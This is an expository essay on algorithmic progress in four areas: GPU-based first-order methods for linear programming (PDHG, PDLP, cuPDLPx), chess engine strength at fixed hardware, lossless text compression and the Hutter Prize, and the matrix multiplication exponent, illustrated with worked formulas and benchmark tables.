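Lower effort may explain part of the plateau. Practitioners had come to regard linear programming as solved, and it was the bottleneck in only a small share of mixed-integer problems, so solver companies had more to gain from other work. Improvement in individual cores had also slowed, and developers had almost no success in parallelizing the simplex method across cores.

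### A method without factorisation

Researchers had proposed simpler step-by-step methods for linear programming since the 1950s, but the early ones still had to solve systems of equations. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which came from image processing, avoids this and instead adjusts a plan and a set of prices for the resources in turn.

For a problem like the workshop's, let x be the plan, y the prices, c the earnings per product and b the supply of each resource. The matrix A lists how much of each resource each product uses, and Aᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. One step of the method is

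x_new = max(0, x + η(c − Aᵀy))

y_new = max(0, y + σ(A(2x_new − x) − b))

where η and σ are step sizes. The first formula increases production of anything that earns more than its resources are worth at current prices, and reduces production of anything that earns less. The second raises the price of a resource that the plan overuses and lowers the price of one in surplus. The term 2x_new − x extends the latest change in the plan by one more step. Without it, the plan and prices can spiral away from the solution.

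Each step needs only two matrix-vector products and simple vector arithmetic. A GPU can compute the entries of these products in parallel, and the products need almost no extra memory.

The drawback of PDHG is that it takes many steps. The simplex method solved the workshop problem exactly in two. Starting from no production and zero prices, with both step sizes at 0.1, PDHG reaches 2 lamps and 1.6 shelves after four steps, when planks first get a price. It then spirals in towards 3 lamps and 1.5 shelves, with an hour worth 0.75 and a plank 0.50. Near the solution, the error shrinks by only about 0.6% per step, so each 10,000-fold reduction takes about 1,600 steps.

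PDLP, a solver that first appeared in 2021 and joined Google's OR-Tools package in 2022, made the method practical with several additions:

- Preconditioning rescales the rows and columns of the matrix so that their entries have similar sizes. If the workshop counted time in blocks of four hours, it could take larger steps and would need about 480 of them instead of 1,600.
- Step-size rules keep the steps as large as possible without letting the method diverge. A separate weight balances η against σ, so that neither the plan nor the prices lag far behind.
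- Restarts make use of the spiral. Because the method circles the solution, an average of its recent positions is often closer to the centre than the latest position. PDLP periodically starts again from such an average.

*cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) describes a newer solver that changes two of these. The solver pulls each new position slightly back towards the starting point of the current run, and begins a new run once the error has fallen far enough. It also replaces PDLP's continual search for a good step size with a simple formula based on the matrix, partly because the search is sequential and suits GPUs poorly.

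### Results on GPUs

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. The first GPU version of PDLP, cuPDLP.jl, appeared in November 2023. Within a year, the developers of COPT, HiGHS and Xpress had added PDLP to their solvers, NVIDIA had built a GPU version into its cuOpt software, and Gurobi had announced plans to follow.

COPT's developers wrote cuPDLP-C, a C version of cuPDLP.jl, only a month after the original. Despite this rapid adoption, GPUs had not overtaken ordinary processors in general. Lu and Yang report that on Mittelmann's independent benchmark, cuPDLP-C was roughly half as fast as the best solver on an ordinary processor.

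GPU solvers have since improved quickly. Lu and colleagues tested cuPDLPx on an NVIDIA H100, using 383 linear programs derived from mixed-integer problems and 49 from Mittelmann's benchmark. They required relative errors of at most 10⁻⁴ in some tests and 10⁻⁸ in others. The first version of cuPDLPx was 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as cuPDLP-C on the larger set and 1.9 to 3.1 times as fast on Mittelmann's problems. If these gains carried over to the earlier comparison, cuPDLPx would be about as fast as the best solver on ordinary processors, but the settings probably differed too much to be sure.

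Version 0.4.0 was 7.1 to 8.4 times as fast as cuPDLP.jl on the larger set and 9.9 to 11.5 times as fast on Mittelmann's. This gain took roughly three years and is about as large as the one Koch and colleagues measured for all linear programming algorithms over two decades. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and they attribute much of the improvement to more efficient GPU code and to a program that simplifies the problem beforehand. A young method also usually has more easy gains left than a mature one.

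Interior-point methods can run on GPUs too, but Lu and Yang call the overall gains modest. Faster factorisation shortens only the time spent on factorisation, and other parts of the computation remain sequential. The gains also depend on the type of factorisation, and one common variant was on average hardly faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor.

### Small problems, high accuracy and corner solutions

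The advantage of a GPU grows with the size of the problem. Lu and Yang found that a GPU made matrix-vector products more than 100 times faster for some of the largest matrices. Small matrices cannot keep its thousands of cores busy, and the time needed to start each short operation adds up over thousands of steps. The cuPDLPx tests reveal little about this weakness because even their "small" problems have at least 100,000 nonzero matrix entries.

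PDHG is also slow to reach high accuracy. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ permits errors of about 0.01%, which is often acceptable for planning, but on a budget of 100 million it could mean overspending by about 10,000. Each further digit of accuracy takes PDHG many more steps, whereas simplex reaches an exact corner, apart from rounding errors.

PDHG, like interior-point methods, stops close to an optimal plan, which may lie between corners of the feasible region when several plans are equally good. Mixed-integer solvers need a corner because the simplex method can restart from it quickly after each branch. Converting the answer to a corner, called crossover, is essentially a simplex computation and therefore sequential. Bixby noted in 2012 that most linear programs that users solve from scratch are the first step of a mixed-integer problem. For these, a GPU can find an approximate answer quickly, but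 crossover, the slow part, may still have to run on an ordinary processor.

### Old method, new hardware

The gains on large problems required both GPUs and PDHG. GPUs do little for the simplex method and only somewhat more for interior-point methods. Lu and Yang's timeline records no adoption of PDLP beyond Google's package in the two years when it ran only on ordinary processors. Most of the major solvers adopted it within a year of the first GPU version.

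The gain therefore comes from the combination of algorithm and hardware, and how much of it counts as algorithmic progress depends on which machine is held fixed. Switching from simplex to PDHG often worsens performance on an ordinary processor but can improve it greatly on a GPU. The comparison of cuPDLP.jl with cuPDLPx is the clearest case of algorithmic progress, since both ran on the same GPU. The comparison of SAT solvers on old and new machines showed a milder dependence on hardware.

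For large problems at moderate accuracy, the plateau after 2004 was temporary. Progress resumed with a method that solver developers had passed over, on hardware that had advanced largely because of demand from deep learning. This suggests that the earlier methods had run out of gains on one kind of machine, not that linear programming itself had reached a limit. For small problems and exact corner solutions, GPUs have not yet created much room for further improvement. The best sign that exact solutions can still improve remains the threefold gain in simplex since about 2015, which Bixby reports only for large models.

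## Chess engines at fixed hardware

Computer chess has an unusually long record of measured playing strength. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, engines gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, with perhaps half the gain coming from faster hardware. Games between the best engines now mostly end in draws from normal starting positions, which makes further progress hard to see in the ratings.

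### The Elo scale

Elo ratings predict scores. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If engine A is rated D points above engine B, its expected score per game is

S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. To get ratings from results, testers turn the formula around:

D = 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

Suppose engines A and B draw 98% of their games and A wins the rest. A then scores 51% (0.49 from draws and 0.02 from wins), a lead of only about 7 Elo points. The lead would stay at 7 even if A needed a thousand times less computation than B to find equally good moves, as long as B still drew 98% of the games.

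### What the engines improved

An engine looks ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on, then estimates how good the resulting positions are. With about 30 legal moves per position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) produces about 810,000 lines of play. Alpha-beta search avoids examining most of them. For example, if the engine has found a move that keeps the game level, it can reject a second move as soon as it finds a reply that wins the engine's queen. Skipping the remaining replies never changes the result of the search. Modern engines also skip moves that merely look bad, or search them less deeply, at the risk of missing a good move.

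Stockfish, the dominant chess engine for years, has become much more selective in its search. In the developers' tests, collected in Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a nominal depth of 30 moves from the starting position, and version 17 examined 6.3 million. The newer version also cuts more lines short before they reach that depth, so the 33-fold reduction in positions does not amount to a 33-fold speedup.

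For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand as a weighted sum of terms for material, king safety and other features, and tuned the weights. In August 2020, Stockfish added a small neural network that evaluates positions inside the alpha-beta search. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine updates the previous calculation instead of starting again. Without these incremental updates, a later version examined 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 16.1.

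Much of the remaining progress comes from mass testing. Volunteers lend their computers to play huge numbers of fast games between the current version and one with a proposed change, and a change that makes the engine only 0.24% faster has an even chance of passing the first test. In a forum discussion, *Computer Chess Progress*, one participant credited software alone with 750 points over 20 years, and another replied that the hardware of 20 years earlier could not have supported so much testing. A comparison at fixed hardware counts only the computation used during play, so it omits the computation used for testing and for training the networks. Stockfish trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network that runs on graphics processors.

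### Stockfish versions on one processor

The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions on the same desktop processor at three time limits, each with a small increment per move.

| Version | Release | 8 seconds per game | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3129 | 3322 | 3393 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
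| 12 (first with a neural network) | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 15.1 | December 2022 | 3488 | 3596 | 3611 |

Stockfish's neural network added 168 points in the fastest games and 90 in the slowest. After that, progress slowed more in the slowest games than in the fastest. In the fastest games, Stockfish gained about 77 points a year up to version 12 and 72 a year from then to version 15.1. In the slowest, the yearly gain fell from 58 points to 36 over the same periods.

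Later releases have made similar gains over their predecessors in the developers' own matches: up to 46 points for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19. Version 19 came out in September 2026, only seven months after version 18.

An earlier plateau in progress did not mean that chess engines had reached their limit. In 2013, Grace reported a large jump in 2008, when the engine Rybka 3 appeared, and no general progress in the five years since. Some rating lists had changed their methods in that period, which makes the cause of the plateau harder to determine.

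### Old and new engines at old and new levels of computation

Developers tune engines for the computers of their day, so part of a newer engine's lead may come from being better adapted to large amounts of computation. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered prize money for an experiment to separate this effect from other software progress. In one proposed match, the old engine runs on hardware from its own time, and testers reduce the new engine's computation until the two are equal. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and testers increase the old engine's computation until the two are equal. Only the second match includes the new engine's advantage from adaptation.

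In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, an engine without a neural network, to match the computing power of an ordinary 1997 PC. It still played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue that year. Engines running on the ordinary PCs of their day didn't reach that level until around 2006. Hippke's curves also give a rough estimate that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the computation used by the winner, Fritz. Better hardware reduced the cost of playing at that level by a factor of far more than 1,000.

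In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. The Elo formula gives an infinite rating difference for a 100% score, so the result sets only a minimum for the gap. Hippke therefore compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021) in games of 30 seconds or less. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one.

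Affordable processors became about 8 times faster over those eight years. Giving Stockfish 3 that much extra computation raised its rating by 189 points. This is half of the 379-point gap on a rating list that includes many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap when Stockfish versions play each other, because such matches exaggerate differences. By this measure, software accounts for 50–70% of the progress.

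Hardware contributed more than software at the 1995 level of play, but software contributed at least as much as hardware at the 2021 level. Newer engines make better use of large amounts of computation than older ones do, which could explain the difference. But the two tests used different engines and covered different periods, and Hippke's matching of old computers to search speeds could be off by a factor of a few.

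### Draws and unbalanced openings

Each season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends with a 100-game match called the superfinal. The results below come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*, which lists the superfinals that Stockfish won.

| Season | Ended | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
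| 14 | February 2019 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5 |
| 16 | October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 54.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53 |
| 22 | April 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 59.5 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

Draws fell from 81 to 36 because the organisers chose openings that put one side, usually Black, in serious trouble. Each engine plays every opening once from each side, so the extra wins often cancel out. *Season 27 superfinal games 71-80* (2024) records five tied pairs in a row, and White won both games in four of them.

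A difference in strength between engines can still show up in unbalanced openings when it doesn't in balanced ones. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes a match whose openings became steadily more unbalanced. Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games. Stockfish then won the last 30 games by nine wins to three, a lead of 70 rating points. Thirty games are a small sample, but Sadler saw the same pattern a season earlier, when the scores were still level at game 51 and Stockfish finished with 18 wins to 9.

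Draws have become more common on rating lists. The Chess Programming Wiki gives an older draw rate of 31.0% for the fast games of CCRL, a group of volunteer testers. CCRL's May 2026 blitz list (2026), which includes many weak engines, shows a rate of 45.9% in nearly two million games. The *Diary STC rating list*, which covers stronger engines, shows 61.9% in 27,000 games.

The choice of openings barely affected the measured progress of early Stockfish versions but mattered more for later ones. In a tournament that Stockfish's developers ran with several sets of openings, version 8 gained 87 points over version 7 with balanced openings and 96 with unbalanced ones. Version 15 gained 42 over version 14 with balanced openings and 74 with unbalanced ones.

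The developers also use a scale based on pairs of games. They count the pairs that each engine wins, give double weight to those it wins 2–0, and take 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. For versions 17 and 14, with equal time, the two scales give very different pictures:

| Openings | Seconds per game | Lead in Elo | Lead on the pair scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 108 | 155 |
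| Balanced | 60 | 72 | 205 |
| Unbalanced | 10 | 165 | 185 |
| Unbalanced | 60 | 164 | 221 |

With balanced openings, version 17's Elo lead over version 14 is a third smaller in longer games, even though its dominance grows. In the 60-second games, version 17 won 13,475 of 35,840 pairs and lost only 131. The other 62% were tied, which lowered its Elo lead.

### The value of a doubling in thinking time

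In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found that each extra level of search was worth about 200 points, with smaller gains above a rating of 2000. A level took about six times as much computation, so a doubling was worth nearly 80. Hippke's experiment with Stockfish 8 covers a much wider range. The average loss from halving its computation was

- 225 points between 68,000 and 4,300 positions per move
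- 101 points between 1.1 million and 68,000
- 24 points between 17.5 million and 1.1 million

The last figure is uncertain, because Hippke played only about 100 games per step at the top of the range. He also notes that the 2013 engine Houdini 3 still gained about 70 points per doubling at 4 million positions per move. But other tests show the same trend. In time odds matches, Stockfish 14 gained only 38 points from having two seconds instead of one, and 84.1% of the games were drawn. The slightly weaker Dragon 2.0 gained 68 points, and 73.4% of its games were drawn.

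Part of this decline comes from the scale. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the engine tester Adam Hair reported that gains shrink much less when he leaves out draws. Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team makes a similar point about ratings based only on wins and losses in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*

Stockfish's data allow a rough check. In matches against version 17 with balanced openings, doubling version 14's time from 40 to 80 seconds improved its result by 26 Elo points, while doubling it from 240 to 480 seconds added only 12. On the pair scale, the same doublings added 61 and 53. The gain from extra time therefore shrank somewhat, but most of the apparent decline came from draws.

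### How close the best engines are to perfect play

With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no engine can average more than half a point per game from that position against a perfect player.

The best evidence that play can reach this ceiling comes from correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over each move. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no decisive games. The 2024 candidates' tournament had 136 draws and one decisive game, in which the deciding move was not among the engine's top five suggestions.

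Some enthusiasts have tried to estimate the rating of perfect play. In the thread *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated data from a 2016 test of Komodo and concluded that extra time would stop helping at about 3700–3800 on CCRL's scale, where every game the engine played against itself would be a draw. Another participant fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that always levels off, so it would produce a ceiling even if the data showed no sign of one.

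The top rating on CCRL's blitz list rose only from 3745 in mid-2021 to 3792 in May 2026, which fits the estimate. But testers can recalibrate such lists, and the ratings depend on test conditions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts the top engines above 4000 on a list for games with shuffled starting positions. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (Regan, Macieja and Haworth) instead relates ratings to players' average errors. Extending such a relationship to zero error would give another estimate, but the measured errors are only as reliable as the engine used to identify them.

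Playing each opening twice, with colors swapped, tests how close engines are to perfect play without extrapolation. Two perfect players would tie every pair of games, because each opening would produce the same result whichever of them had White. Two copies of Stockfish 17.1, differing only in their access to endgame tables, played 25,000 pairs from unbalanced openings at ten seconds per game. They failed to tie 43% of the pairs, and in each of those at least one copy made a mistake that changed the result. The share of pairs with such mistakes may be higher, since errors in two games can cancel out. At this speed, Stockfish is far from perfect in difficult positions, even if it can hold a draw from the normal starting position when given days to think.

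Endgame tablebases give the exact value of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, which covers a small part of the game. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate. If an engine already plays these positions perfectly, access to the tables should not help it. In 2018, tables for up to four pieces gave a development version of Stockfish 10 no benefit, tables for up to five gave it 9 points, and tables for up to six gave it 20.

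The benefit of using six-piece endgame tables fell from about 16 points for Stockfish 11 to 7 for version 12, 3 for version 15 and effectively zero (−1.3 ± 1.5) for version 17.1. Stockfish now loses almost nothing by working out these endgames itself. It may still choose some wrong moves, because the time spent looking up positions could offset a small benefit from correcting them. The tables also provide no direct evidence about middlegames, where most of the 32 pieces may still be on the board.

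### The same strength with less computation

Chess engines can keep becoming more efficient after their scores reach a ceiling. If an older engine needs an hour per move to play perfectly and a newer one needs a second, a match at an hour per move will end level. The score no longer measures the improvement, as happens on machine learning benchmarks when models approach 100%. Testers can measure it by giving the older engine more time than the newer one until the two perform equally.

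| Older engine | Newer engine | Length of newer engine's games | Extra time needed by older engine | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | up to 30 seconds | 32 times | about 54% |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 10 seconds | 6 times | about 75% |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 60 seconds | 16 times | about 140% |

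The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the developers' data stop at eight times the thinking time, where Stockfish 14 was still behind. These tests also measure efficiency at the newer engine's level, so they include the adaptation that Christiano wanted to separate out, and they leave out the growing amount of computation used for training. Even so, they show no slowdown in efficiency gains over a period when rating gains from balanced openings were shrinking.

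No known result establishes when these gains must end. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a generalised version of chess takes exponential time as the board grows. This lower bound on the order of growth does not determine how much computation the ordinary 8×8 board requires.

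## Lossless text compression and the entropy limit

Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits so that a decompressor can restore it exactly. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that compression has a limit, called entropy, which depends on how predictable the data are. Nobody knows what this limit is for English text, but progress is easy to measure because developers have been competing since 2006 to compress the same Wikipedia files.

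### Why compression has a floor

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, which is 0.152 bits for heads and 3.322 for tails. Entropy is the average:

H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per flip

No code can record a long series of flips in fewer bits on average, because there are too many likely series. About 2^464 series of 1,000 flips contain exactly 100 tails, and all are equally likely. There are fewer than 2^454 files shorter than 454 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these series can be compressed that far. The number of tails also varies, and recording it takes about 5 bits, which brings the total to about 469 bits.

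Simple codes use more bits than the entropy. David Huffman's method, which gzip uses, finds the best code that uses a whole number of bits for each symbol. In *The Hutter Prize*, Bell applies it to the phrase "Betty beat the best bet" and gets 2.70 bits per character, close to the entropy of 2.65. But when it codes the flips of a heavily biased coin one at a time, it needs a full bit for each, more than twice the entropy. The waste is greatest when one outcome is very likely, as the next letter often is in English.

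### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by turning the whole message into one number between 0 and 1. For the coin, heads gets the range from 0 to 0.9 and tails the range from 0.9 to 1. Each further flip divides the current range in the same proportions. The sequence heads, heads, tails narrows the range to 0–0.9, then 0–0.81, then 0.729–0.81.

Any number in the last range, such as 0.75, identifies these three flips. The range is 0.081 wide, which is the probability of the sequence (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), and specifying a range that narrow takes about −log₂ 0.081 = 3.6 bits, plus rounding. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) puts this overhead at a couple of bits for the whole message, however long it is. The decoder retraces the steps, starting with the first flip, which must be heads because 0.75 is below 0.9.

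The proportions can change at every step, as long as the decoder can work out the same probabilities from what it has already decoded. Any program that predicts the next symbol can therefore compress text. If it gives "u" a 98% chance after "q", encoding the "u" takes only 0.03 bits. *tufazip* (He, 2026) explains that doubling the probability of the symbol that actually comes next saves one bit, and that the total number of bits is the same quantity that language models are trained to minimise.

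Inaccurate predictions make the compressed file larger. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a program that assigns heads a probability of 80% uses 0.522 bits per flip, and one that assigns 50% uses a full bit.

### Estimates for English

Nobody knows the true probabilities for text, so its entropy has to be estimated. In a 1951 experiment, Shannon showed people a passage and had them guess the next letter until they were right. With 100 letters of context, their first guess was right about 80% of the time. The number of guesses for each letter encodes the text, because someone who guessed in exactly the same way could use those numbers to reconstruct the passage. From these counts, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The lower figure assumes that people guess in the best possible order, so it isn't a proved lower bound.

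Later estimates did little to narrow the range:

- In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter and arrived at about 1.3 bits.
- In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM used a statistical model of three-word sequences to get an upper bound of 1.75 bits, for text that included capitals and punctuation.
- In 2019 Geng Ren, Shuntaro Takahashi and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii repeated the guessing experiment with online workers and estimated 1.22 bits.

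The limit for a single file is different. It is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this length for every file. Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent set of axioms can establish lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity only up to some fixed length, which is at most a few kilobytes for the standard axioms of mathematics. Those axioms therefore can't be used to prove that a one-megabyte program could not output a gigabyte of Wikipedia, though nobody expects such a program to exist.

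Theorists therefore know that entropy limits lossless text compression, but they do not know the value of that limit, as they do for comparison sorting. Scaling laws for language models include an "irreducible loss" term for the same unknown limit, which researchers estimate by extrapolation.

### The Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter started the Hutter Prize in 2006. Entrants now compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive, which includes the decompressor. If the decompressor didn't count, an entrant could hide the whole file in it.

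The programs may use up to 10 GB of memory but no GPU. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on one core of the official test laptop. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the last, and its prize is €500,000 multiplied by the percentage reduction.

The table's records come from the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Until early 2020 the contest used enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same text. One byte is nearly always one character, so compressing a billion bytes to 110.8 MB works out to about 0.89 bits per character.

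| Date | Program | File | Size (MB) | Bits per character | Yearly fall in size since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f (baseline) | enwik8 | 18.32 | 1.47 | – |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | enwik8 | 17.07 | 1.37 | 13% |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | enwik8 | 16.48 | 1.32 | 5.4% |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | enwik8 | 15.95 | 1.28 | 1.6% |
| November 2017 | phda9 | enwik8 | 15.28 | 1.22 | 0.5% |
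| July 2019 | phda9 1.8 (baseline) | enwik9 | 116.67 | 0.93 | – |
| May 2021 | starlit | enwik9 | 115.35 | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | enwik9 | 114.16 | 0.91 | 0.5% |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | enwik9 | 112.58 | 0.90 | 2.5% |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | enwik9 | 110.79 | 0.89 | 2.7% |

The drop from 1.22 to 0.93 bits per character between 2017 and 2019 comes mostly from the larger file, enwik9, which gives a program more text to learn from. Version 1.8 of phda9 compresses enwik8 to 1.20 bits per character and enwik9 to 0.93.

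The yearly gain in the records fell from 13% to 0.5% up to 2017, which looks like saturation, but in 2023 and 2024 it rose to about five times its previous rate. Low effort may explain part of the earlier slowdown, since one programmer, Alexander Rhatushnyak, won all four awards up to 2017. The original fund paid only €500 for each percent of improvement (Fraser, 2026, *The Hutter Prize*). The reward rose tenfold in 2020, and several new people have won since. But money can't be the whole explanation, because progress stayed slow until 2023.

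How fast the field is approaching its floor also depends on where that floor is. From 2019 to 2024, the record compressed size of enwik9 fell by 5%, or 1% a year. That drop would have closed 35% of the gap to a floor of 100 MB (about 8% a year), but only 10% of the gap to a floor of 60 MB (about 2% a year).

Overestimating a limit can make a field look finished. In 2006, Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* summarised Shannon's estimate as about 1 bit per character. A version of paq8hp12, the 2007 winner, compresses enwik9 to 1.06 bits per character. If 1 bit were the limit, only 6% would have been left to gain, but the best results are now more than 20% smaller than that version's.

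### What the time and hardware limits hide

Most of the leading programs use context mixing, which combines many small predictors. Each predictor uses a different part of the preceding text, such as the last three letters or the previous word, and the program gives more weight to those that have recently been accurate. Adding predictors usually improves compression but makes the program slower.

Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* also uses enwik9, but it has no limits on time or hardware. The table below combines results from it with He's September 2026 result for tufazip. Sizes include the decompressor but not the compressor, so fx2-cmix scores slightly better here than in the prize. The running times come from different machines.

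| Program | Method | Total size (MB) | Bits per character | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.58 | 2 minutes |
| durilca'kingsize | Counts of what follows each context | 127.8 | 1.02 | 23 minutes |
| fx2-cmix | Context mixing | 110.4 | 0.88 | 76 hours |
| cmix v21 | Context mixing | 108.2 | 0.87 | 173 hours |
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer neural network | 107.3 | 0.86 | 67 hours, with a GPU |
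| tufazip | Transformer neural network | 105.4 | 0.84 | about a week, on two GPUs |

The prize's limits clearly delayed its records. In June 2021 Byron Knoll entered cmix-hp, which scores 113.71 MB on Mahoney's benchmark. In the email thread *Re* (Hutter and Mahoney, 2021), Hutter rejected it as too slow and said that its running time should ideally be halved. Fast cmix won the prize two years later with practically the same benchmark score, 113.75 MB. The apparently slow progress in compression between 2021 and 2023 was therefore progress in speed. The organisers also relaxed the time limit by 40% at some point after Knoll's entry, so later winners could use more computation.

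Later entrants still had to trade compression against time. *fx2-cmix* dropped 13 predictors and 3 of the components that combine predictions, partly to leave time for a more complex model elsewhere. In the newer entry *cmix-obias*, 15 optimisations increased speed by 76%, and the time saved went to a larger neural network.

Without the prize's limits, tufazip produced a result 4.5% smaller than fx2-cmix's, nearly as large a gain as prize entries made between 2019 and 2024. But its two Nvidia B200 GPUs can do tens of thousands of times as many operations per second as a laptop core. The limits delayed the records by several years, but they don't explain all of the flattening, because far more computation reduced the size by only a few percent.

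Progress without the limits has also sped up. When He submitted tufazip on 7 September 2026, only one entry on the benchmark was smaller. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that a dozen programs could beat it by 21 November. All are hybrids that combine neural networks with other kinds of predictor.

### Language models and the cost of the model

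Large language models compress text much further if their own size isn't counted. Wizwand's *data compression*, a list of benchmark results, shows Llama-3.2-1B reducing enwik9 to 8.5% of its original size. The model's roughly 1.24 billion parameters take up about 2.5 GB at two bytes each.

Fabrice Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a much smaller language model, but a commenter in the forum thread *Fabrice Bellard's TS Zip* says the download is still 159 MB.

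| System | Compressed text (MB) | Bits per character | Text plus model (MB) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85 | 0.68 | about 2,560 | about 20 |
| ts_zip | 135.4 | 1.08 | 294.7 | 2.36 |
| tufazip | about 101 | 0.81 | 105.4 | 0.84 |

With the model included, Llama's output is more than twice as large as the original file, and ts_zip does only slightly better than gzip. Tufazip largely avoids this problem by starting from a trained model that takes up 4.33 MB, expanding it to 163 million parameters and training it further on the text it has just compressed. The decompressor repeats this training on the text it has just recovered, so the final weights don't have to be stored.

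The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* objects that counting the model's size toward the compressed total excludes the large scales at which modern AI improves. The model's size matters less for longer texts. Llama saves about 16 MB per gigabyte compared with tufazip, so it would make up for its 2.5 GB after roughly 155 GB of similar text. The true break-even point is probably higher, because tufazip would also improve with more text to learn from.

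Whether to include the model's size in the compressed total depends on which limit is being estimated. For the shortest description of one file, it must be included. The entropy limit, however, applies when the encoder and decoder already know the probabilities, and Shannon's experiments did not count what his volunteers had learned from years of reading. Figures that exclude the model are therefore more relevant for estimating the entropy of English.

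Llama's 0.68 bits may still be too optimistic, because language models usually train on Wikipedia and may partly remember it. New text avoids this problem. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) used a small language model to compress a document published after the model's training ended. It needed 0.723 bits per byte, well below the 1.2 to 1.3 bits from most experiments with people, though one document may be unusually predictable.

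These methods are far from practical for everyday use. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* found in 2026 that language models took much more time and computing power than traditional compressors, and that their results depended heavily on the kind of text.

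## The exponent of matrix multiplication

The textbook way to multiply two n×n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and computing each one takes n multiplications. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω (omega), is the smallest number such that, for every exponent c above it, some algorithm needs at most a constant multiple of nᶜ operations. ω cannot be less than 2 because, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024) note in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, any algorithm must output n² entries.

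Theorists had lowered the upper bound on ω from 3 to 2.3755 by 1990, then made almost no progress for 36 years. In autumn 2026, OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 and then proved that ω is exactly 9/4. The proof lets researchers calculate how far the bound was from its limit at every stage of its history, which nobody can do for text compression.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The textbook method uses eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven:

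p₁ = a(f − h), p₂ = (a + b)h, p₃ = (c + d)e, p₄ = d(g − e)

p₅ = (a + d)(e + h), p₆ = (b − d)(g + h), p₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

The entries of the answer are sums and differences of these products:

- top left: p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆
- top right: p₁ + p₂
- bottom left: p₃ + p₄
- bottom right: p₁ + p₅ − p₃ − p₇

For example, p₁ + p₂ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is the correct top-right entry.

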